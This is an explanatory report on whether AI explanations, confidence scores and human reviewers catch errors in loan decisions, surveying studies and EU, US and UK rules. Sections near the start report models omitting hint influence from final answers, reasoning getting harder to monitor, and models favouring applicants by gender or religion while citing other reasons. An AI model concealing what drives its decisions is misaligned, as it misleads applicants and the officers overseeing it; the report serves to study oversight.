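The exact percentages are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Two automatic judges gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases, and no person labelled a sample to check which was more accurate.

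How well the trigger works also depends on which text it checks. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are short. In either case, an officer who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

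*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to notice a real argument for the hinted option, which the text would then report correctly. This is a fair objection to calling such a model deceptive, but a review trigger can respond only to what the text contains, so it still can't detect a hint the text omits. The problem may be getting worse, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

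### What the reasons leave out of loan decisions

Hints in exam questions are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They used software to propose features that might influence a decision and to write two versions of each application that differed only in that feature. They looked for features that shifted decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, and that the model cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed between versions.

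Five of the seven models approved more applications from women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formal writing by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions than for others, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

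An officer who read only one of the responses would find a sensible argument about debt. She would have to compare the two to discover the role of religion. This result is more troubling for the use of written reasons than the hint tests are, because in those tests a reader at least knows what to look for.

The differences are averages over applications that software had altered, and some alterations may have changed more than the researchers intended. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed features for that reason. Not every unstated influence is unfair, either. A person's religion has no place in a loan decision, but fluency in English might matter for some jobs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their behavior varied. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the others, sometimes to call them irrelevant.

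Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion by asking something else: does a model's explanation help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case? They gave 18 models descriptions of patients, employees and other people, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a person who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is:

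normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped the observers more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model, which suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons.

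Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for instance, faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

The two loan-relevant findings are compatible. An explanation can convey most of what matters to a decision, such as income and debt, and still omit an influence that changes a few decisions in a hundred. Mayne and colleagues measure how much explanations convey overall, which would barely reflect such an omission. In their income task, explanations were more misleading when education was changed, but not when sex or race was. Their observers were also language models, so the study doesn't establish how much a loan officer would learn from the explanations.

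### Language models as explainers of a credit model

Many lenders will keep an ordinary credit model and use a language model only to put the reasons for its predictions into words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested two ways to do this, using data on 39,239 loans from the American company LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a more complicated model built from many decision trees. For 500 loans, they ranked the 24 features by their contribution to each prediction, using the regression's coefficients and SHAP.

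When three language models had to repeat the ranking they were given, they made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changing "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months". In the other test, the language models saw the borrower's details and the predicted risk but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important features. The table gives the average share they got right.

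| Credit model | Prompt | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No examples | 20% | 6% | 7% |
| Logistic regression | Two examples | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| XGBoost | No examples | 21% | 23% | 10% |
| XGBoost | Two examples | 38% | 32% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right on average. Without examples, three of the six results were below that and the others only slightly above it. The language models had no access to the credit model, so they could only name what usually matters in lending. An officer would find such reasons convincing because they match what she already expects, but she would learn nothing about the credit model.

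Geng and colleagues used language models that newer ones have surpassed, and the SHAP rankings they treated as correct have weaknesses too. A newer language model may know more about lending, but it still can't work out from a borrower's details how one company's credit model weighs them. The good result is also limited, because the language models only copied lists of names. Geng and colleagues didn't test whether the models would stay accurate when writing full sentences, where they could get the direction of an effect wrong or invent a cause.

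### What written reasons can trigger

An officer should review the file if a recommendation cites the applicant's religion, gives an income that differs from the payslip, or mentions a missing document. Lenders who can see the chain of thought should search it for such statements too, because the final answer leaves so much out.

The absence of such statements can't be a reason to skip a review. Suppose a sentence about religion changes the recommendation on 100 applications a month. If the language model mentions religion in its reasons as rarely as Claude Sonnet 4 did, searching those reasons will find about 12 of the 100. Running every application a second time without the sentence would find most of the rest, because a changed recommendation would trigger the review whatever reasons the model gave. That would double the computing cost, and it works only for influences that somebody thought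 to test. The studies by Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a lender might overlook writing style, for example.

When the language model only rewrites a credit model's reasons, the lender can check the explanation more easily. Software can compare the features named in the text with the ranking the language model received, and hold back any explanation that adds or drops a feature. This check would have caught "past 2 months". The credit model's output may still be good when the explanation fails the check, so the lender should have the text rewritten before an officer spends 20 minutes on the case.

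## How explanations and scores change what reviewers decide

A loan officer can have a tested confidence score and a faithful explanation on her screen and still let a wrong refusal stand. The usual argument for explanations assumes that they make this less likely. It runs as follows:

1. Oversight is worth having only if reviewers catch the system's errors.
2. Reviewers can't catch errors without knowing the system's reasons.
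3. Explanations give them those reasons.
4. Oversight therefore needs explanations.

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group polled 30 experts in 2025, and most seem to accept something like this. Data Privacy Brasil quotes Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank, who warned that reviewers rubber-stamp a system's conclusions when they can't see how it reached them. The panel's doubts are mainly about the third step. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that reasoning systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute favours explanations but thinks strong oversight and expertise have to take over where a system can't provide them.

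### Is an accurate model enough?

Some philosophers think a sufficiently accurate system doesn't have to be explainable. Buijsman (2026) sets out their case in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* before answering it. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can trust a chemotherapy dose if a reliable process produced it. Good test results alone don't meet their standard of reliability. A program that inferred criminality from faces would fail it even if it tested well, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality. London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed. Krishnan adds that an organisation can find discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups. The lender could discover its postcode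 penalty this way without explaining individual refusals.

Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter and argues that they are a reason to provide explanations. When a person makes the final decision, an accurate model helps only if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. He cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a system with 86% accuracy. The control group was right 55.5% of the time before seeing the system's verdict and 53.9% after. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. This can't fully explain the drop, because switching to such an accurate system's answer in the other 28% of disagreements should have helped. The system may have done worse than usual on the reviews in the test.

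Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these problems, nobody can object to it based on outcomes. A critic could also draw a different conclusion from his evidence, that the reviewer should be removed.

Earlier research gives that critic some support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Teams tended to gain when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but the finding about relative skill still suggests that the lender should send officers the applications they judge better than its model does.

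### Catching errors without the system's reasons

The second step of the argument is too strong. An officer who compares the payslip with the form will catch the extra zero without knowing anything about the model. Reviewers can even work without seeing the system's output. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI assistance, knowing only that they are complicated cases. If she rejects a claim, she can give her own reasons. He also describes hospital software that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would narrow them down, without indicating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to explain her diagnosis.

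Buijsman's conclusion is therefore milder than his title suggests. He wants someone to be able to explain the decision, which doesn't always require explaining the model. He advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision. The lender's model is one of these, because it recommends approval or refusal and the officer then chooses between the same two options.

The reasons for the model's decision matter more when somebody has to repair the model. An officer who assessed the nurse's application from scratch might approve it without learning that the model had penalised her for moving house. The nurse would get her loan, but the model would keep rejecting other applicants who had moved often.

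### Confidence scores and explanations on the same task

Researchers have run the most experiments on the third step. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores and explanations on the same task. They asked 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more for a small bonus. In each case they gave their own answer before choosing whether to keep it or use the model's.

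Half the participants saw a confidence score, shown as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They used the model's answer more often than the other half did, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. People without scores relied on the model about equally at all confidence levels. The scores therefore helped participants judge when to follow the model, even in a version where they had to hand over the decision without seeing its answer.

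But final accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. The model was more accurate at every confidence level, so when a low score signaled that participants should rely on their own judgment, that judgment was still less accurate than the model's. An officer reviewing a thin credit file is in a similar position.

Instead of a score, participants in the second experiment saw a SHAP chart of what had moved the prediction up or down. The chart had no measurable effect on when they followed the model, and their accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly. With only nine people in each group (chart, score or neither), the comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

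A larger early study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested people on product reviews and law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if it came with an explanation. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Explanations gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias, but the biased models still lowered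 accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result. People were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although they had become more confident. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study weakly confirms the earlier result.

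Buijsman argues that such results are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. In several studies, people who saw feature rankings or counterfactuals were no better at predicting the system's next output, so they probably hadn't understood it. His criticism of these tools is fair, but a lender still has to choose among the explanations it can get. The criticism also makes his own claim hard to test, because he could dismiss any explanation that failed as not really explaining.

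Explanations reduced reliance in one experiment. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. Puzzles may be an unusually favourable case for explanations, since readers can often check each step themselves.

### When a written rationale persuades

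*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, involving Harvard Business School, on the fluent reasons a language model writes. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social aims. In the experiment, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries on health equity to decide which should go on to the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

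Screeners who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who had none. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a factual criterion, screeners followed the recommendation equally often whether or not it came with a rationale. On matters of judgement, they followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts were as easily swayed as other screeners.

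The first version of the paper left open whether this extra agreement was a good thing. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports on 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone, but rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes newer work on the experiment, which found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

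The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales beat having no AI, but neither finds that rationales helped. The measure of quality is less certain than in a test with known answers, because the panel could be wrong about an unusual project. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model might give better recommendations, but its rationales could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

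Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's rationales were plausible accounts, not records of how it reached its recommendations. They also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. The rationale may have given them something to check, but people who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more. In the FCA's consumer experiment, fuller explanations made people more confident but no better at catching bad logic.

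This gives the lender reason to be suspicious of a sentence such as "the applicant's business prospects appear limited", which an officer can't easily prove wrong. She can check a sentence such as "no tax return for last year" by opening the file.

### Automation bias and good models

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Even a diligent officer may think it sensible to skim the next file if the model was right about the last 50 she reviewed.

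A better model can lead to worse decisions. Buijsman cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. Experience helped recruiters who had the weaker system but hurt those who had the stronger one, so an organisation can't assume that its senior staff will avoid this problem.

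Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on a related incentive problem: as an AI system becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it may become harder and more expensive. Suppose a careful check takes effort that an officer values at £4, and the lender pays her a bonus for each error she finds. If one output in four is wrong, a £16 bonus makes checking worthwhile. If only one in 50 is wrong, the bonus has to be £200, even if she never misses an error.

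Confidence triggers give reviewers more reason to keep looking for mistakes, because the outputs they flag are wrong more often than average. In the lender's score bands, 30% of the 1,500 lowest-scoring outputs are wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs, so an officer reviewing that group would come across a mistake in every third or fourth file.

Telling reviewers that a model is unreliable seems to only slightly reduce how often they agree with it. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman also cites, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. Seeing the model make mistakes also had some effect, but people still agreed with it about 75% of the time when feedback showed an accuracy of 55%.

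Training can also backfire. In a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem did 23% worse than colleagues without it. The drop was 29% for consultants who had a short training session on GPT-4 and 16% for those who hadn't. The training may have taught them how to use the tool but not when to distrust it. A lender should run its planted-error test before and after any training.

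### Evidence from lending and investment

The most encouraging evidence comes from a field experiment described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The researcher Tian Lu varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing these factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more selective and more likely to improve the decision.

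The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which the algorithm's reasons looked inconsistent. For example, a model might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a steady job and a clean repayment record. Lu found that evaluators who overruled the algorithm in such cases often corrected a mistake, but that disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly refused fewer applicants without significantly increasing risky approvals. The interview gives no sample size or effect sizes, so a lender can't use it to estimate its own gains.

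Lu's result seems to conflict with that of the MIT Solve experiment, possibly because the two studies used different kinds of explanation. A list of factors can visibly contradict the recommendation or the file. A language model's rationale tends to obscure such contradictions, because the model writes a coherent case for whatever it recommends. If that is why the results differ, the lender should show officers the conflicting facts before any written rationale.

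An experiment at a German savings bank tested how a human reviewer affects customers' responses. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a model that advised customers on investing in personal loans. Bankers saw its advice and decided what the bank would recommend. They changed the type of advice, but its average quality stayed about the same.

The researchers then gave customers money to invest, recorded their first choices, and randomly assigned each customer to receive advice from the AI alone, from a banker working with the AI, or from the same combination presented as a banker's advice. Customers followed the joint advice more than the AI's, especially on riskier investments, and this left them better off. They followed it about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI.

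The bankers hadn't improved the advice on average, so the customers weren't responding to better advice. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust. Customers benefited from following the advice because it was good, but the same trust would probably have cost them money if the advice had been bad. Telling loan applicants that "a loan officer reviewed your application" may likewise make a refusal more acceptable without making it more accurate, so customer satisfaction is a poor measure of review quality.

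### What a queue of doubtful cases does to a reviewer

What an officer knows about the model's output can change her accuracy, and so can the kinds of case in her queue.

Bondi and colleagues (2022) ran a study with wildlife-camera photographs that a model had deferred to people. They varied whether participants knew that the model had deferred the case and whether they saw its prediction. People did best when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm from seeing the prediction as anchoring, meaning that people stayed too close to the first answer they saw. In a deferred case, the system has already flagged that answer as unreliable.

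The lender could therefore tell the officer that the model was unsure about the electrician without revealing that it leaned towards refusal. It couldn't do this with the nurse, because the officer has to see the reason that triggered her review. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an objection from Banerjee and colleagues, who argue that reviewers get no help from the model on the hardest cases. Hiding the recommendation but keeping links to relevant documents would partly answer that objection.

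Pesenti and colleagues tested how the mix of cases affects reviewers. They first showed that deferral rules tend to send people a disproportionate share of cases from classes that were rare in the training data. On chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When three rules each deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of that class. On galaxy photographs, making one class scarce in training raised its share of the deferred images from about half to about 90% under two of the rules, and to 67% under the third.

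They then asked people recruited online to classify 150 deferred galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. After exclusions, 226 participants remained. Some saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth galaxies. Nobody received feedback.

| Share of smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

Accuracy was significantly lower in the last row than in either of the first two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The same pattern appeared for non-smooth galaxies when they were the majority. This is surprising because airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare targets, whereas these participants did worst on the common kind.

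Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix of answers, like students who change a correct answer because they have already chosen B four times in a row. In the lopsided groups, the longer a participant had repeated the same answer, the more likely a switch was to be wrong. This part of the analysis was exploratory. The participants were also laypeople judging ambiguous pictures, while a loan officer has documents to consult and may learn the usual mix over time.

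The lender's queue could easily fill with applications that should be refused. Most past borrowers repaid, so the model's training data contains few defaulters, and its predictions may be least certain for applicants who resemble them. If nine out of ten deferred applications should be refused, an officer who has just refused eight people in a row may feel that the ninth deserves a chance. Telling officers the expected mix might help, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest, though they did not test it. The lender can check for the effect by using the same mix in its planted-error test as in the real queue, since officers who do well on a balanced set may do worse on the real one.

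### Deciding before seeing the output

An officer can't anchor on the model's decision if she makes a provisional one before seeing it. The results on wildlife photographs support this, as does the apartment experiment in which people estimated prices first.

The disadvantage of deciding first is that people become attached to their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer reduced participants' odds of adopting a conflicting one by about 42%. This helps if confident people are usually right. The hotel-review participants also answered first, and most of the time they ignored a much more accurate system. Deciding first is therefore best for cases where officers are more accurate than the model.

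A second officer could settle disagreements. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of the applications in the queue and officers are wrong on 15%, independently of each other. They will disagree about 36% of the time, because one is right and the other wrong:

0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.36

With the same 500 hours a month, staff could give about 1,100 applications a first review and send about 400 of those to a second officer. The second reviews would take time from another 400 applications, which would go unreviewed. The gain would be smaller if the officers and the model tended to make the same mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues found in their income task.

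### Explanations that an officer can check

Explanations seem to work better when reviewers can use them to check the output quickly. Buijsman cites two studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance and improved performance. De Jong and colleagues used partial explanations, which leave some of the thinking to the reader. The loan evaluators in Lu's study also benefited from reasons they could compare with the case.

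An officer will probably ignore an explanation if checking it takes as long as assessing the application from scratch. The lender can make checking cheaper by linking each reason to the document it came from:

| Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|
| Income strongly supports approval | Form: £300,000. Payslip: £30,000 |
| Weak repayment record | One missed payment. Date of birth on that account differs from the applicant's |
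| Short trading history | First tax return covers last year. No earlier accounts in the file |

The first two entries on the right already point to a possible error. Software can find such conflicts without explaining the model, so part of the benefit may come from better document checks. To find out, the lender could compare three screens in its planted-error test: the ordinary explanation, the conflicts alone, and both together.

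Even a good link covers only what the explanation mentions, and a wrong entry can appear last among the reasons, as might happen with the teaching assistant's length of employment. Reviewers should spend some of the 20 minutes checking a fixed list of important entries, whatever the explanation lists first.

### Enough time for each case

There is little evidence on how much extra review time helps. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time and made worse decisions when they had the better system. MIT Solve's screeners overruled more factual recommendations when they clicked more. Neither study randomly assigned people to work quickly or slowly, so neither shows that more time would have improved their decisions. Zhang and colleagues made everyone wait ten seconds before answering, so they had no comparison group without the delay. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger,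 Mahlow and colleagues (2025) complain that rules on human review rarely take enough account of workload, stress and fatigue.

The lender has to protect review time when its queue grows. In a month when 2,400 applications fall below the 80% threshold, the same 500 hours allow only 12.5 minutes each. A manager may prefer shorter reviews to a backlog, especially if performance targets are based on the number of finished files. The lender could measure the effect on error detection by running its planted-error test at 12 minutes and at 20. If the hit rate is almost the same, shorter reviews would let officers cover more cases. If it is much lower at 12 minutes, the lender should hire more officers or let applicants wait.

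A minimum time on the screen is easy to enforce, but an officer can leave a file open while she answers her email. The lender would learn more from records of which documents she opened, although opening a payslip doesn't mean she compared it with the form.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

The Spanish police officers who followed VioGén's risk assessments in 95% of cases could have been excellent reviewers or useless ones. Suppose three teams review 1,000 outputs each, and each team accepts 950:

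| | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Team that objects at random | 50 | 3 | 47 | 94 |
| Team that objects only to obvious errors | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |

All three have an approval rate of 95%, in the sense of accepting the system's output. The rate depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the reviewers' hit rate (*H*) and their false-alarm rate (*F*):

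approval rate = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *F*) + *e* × (1 − *H*)

Many combinations of the three give a 95% approval rate. A low rate is no more conclusive, since officers can also reject outputs at random. Lu found that excessive disagreement made loan decisions worse, which is a reason not to set a target for overrides.

The overturn rate becomes useful once the lender has an independent estimate of how many outputs are wrong. Suppose 450 of the 1,500 outputs in the queue are wrong. The lender requires officers to catch 80% of wrong outputs and overturn no more than 5% of correct ones, so officers performing at those levels should overturn about 412 outputs, or 27.5%. If they overturn only 75, they can't have caught more than 75 errors, so at least 375 wrong decisions got through. Data Privacy Brasil reports advice to compare rejection rates in practice with those seen in testing, and this is probably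 the best use of that advice.

The lender can make the same comparison for each officer if it assigns cases at random. An officer with 60 cases a month should overturn 16 or 17 on average, though chance alone could produce anything from about 10 to 23. If she overturns two, a senior underwriter should redo some of the files she accepted before anyone concludes that she isn't reading them. She may have had an unusually easy month or learned that her manager dislikes overrides.

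## What laws and regulators require of explanations and human review

The lender has so far chosen its own review threshold, error limits and reviewing time, and the law mostly lets it. Lawmakers have focused more on what a refused applicant can ask for and what an overseer must be able to do than on which cases a person has to check.

The main EU rules are the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. In the United States, Regulation B governs how lenders explain refusals. Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor, covers the risks of using models. In Britain, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice.

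| Rule | Local explanation | Global description | Confidence measure | Trigger for review | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only "where applicable" | Yes | Accuracy of the whole system | No | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs | Overseers must understand capacities and limits | No | No | None for credit |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No | No | No | Logs for at least six months |
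| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | Role of the system in the decision | No | No | None |
| GDPR | Yes, on request | Logic involved | No | Applicant's request | One month to answer |
| Consumer credit directive | Yes, on request | Logic and risks of the processing | No | Applicant's request | None |
| Regulation B (US) | Yes, main reasons for refusal | No | No | No | 30 days to notify |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | No | Yes, in model records | Performance of the whole model | Lender sets its own | None |
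| FCA examples (UK) | Decisions that firms can explain | Limits of the AI, for consumers | Controls on accuracy | Escalation triggers | Nothing binding |

None of the laws in the table requires a confidence score for each output. The two EU rules that can send a loan application to a person do so only when the applicant asks, regardless of the model's confidence.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and lenders

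The AI Act divides most duties between *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. If the lender used a model it had bought to offer its loans in Ireland, the supplier would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer. If the lender had built the model itself, it would be both.

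Article 13 covers what the supplier must tell the lender. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and describe the training data. This is mostly a global description, and a shortage of self-employed applicants in the training data would belong in it. The supplier must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the supplier of an opaque model could argue that it has nothing to describe.

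Article 14 deals with the overseer. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the available interpretation tools
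- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

A loan officer could have all the tools on this list and still miss most planted errors. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator might still argue that people can't "effectively" oversee such a system, as the article's first paragraph requires, and the lender's test results would help settle that argument.

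It is also debatable whether the lender may leave 8,500 applications without a reviewer. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. It requires two people to verify each result only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend a person to check every output of other high-risk systems. But an overseer must be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", which is impossible if no one sees the refusal. Triggers, random checks and a way for applicants to object would make the lender's position much easier to defend.

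Under the original wording of Article 26, shown on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the lender itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and tell applicants that it is in use. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.

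The July amendments relaxed a different duty, on general AI literacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations now have to support the development of their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. This doesn't permit the lender to use untrained reviewers, since Article 26 separately requires reviewers to be competent.

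### Article 86 and the postponed dates

The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives an affected person the right to ask for an explanation when a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

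For the electrician, that might mean learning that the model recommended refusal, that an officer made the final decision, and that both gave most weight to his short trading history. The article doesn't entitle him to the model's 62% confidence score or to another review. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) treats explanation as something people often need before they can claim compensation or go to court. An explanation that repeated the lender's general policy would be of little use for either purpose.

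Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products or their safety components will apply from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Under the Act's transitional rules, a private lender's existing system is generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after they begin to apply.

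Article 86 seems to apply from an earlier date. The amendments postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right doesn't cover any system until December 2027. Answering a few requests early would probably hurt the lender less than losing that argument.

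### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

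The 8,500 unreviewed refusals and approvals are plainly automated. Whether the other 1,500 are too depends on what the officers do. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and exclude token involvement. Article 22 would therefore still apply to the lender if an officer clicked "accept" on every file.

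A company that only supplies a credit score may also be making an automated decision under EU law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied lenders with scores for how likely people were to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide about the contract.

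The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's final refusal counted, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The ruling doesn't set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. A lender whose officers followed an agency's score in 95% of cases would have reason to worry, though its planted-error test would be better evidence of whether they judge independently than the agreement rate.

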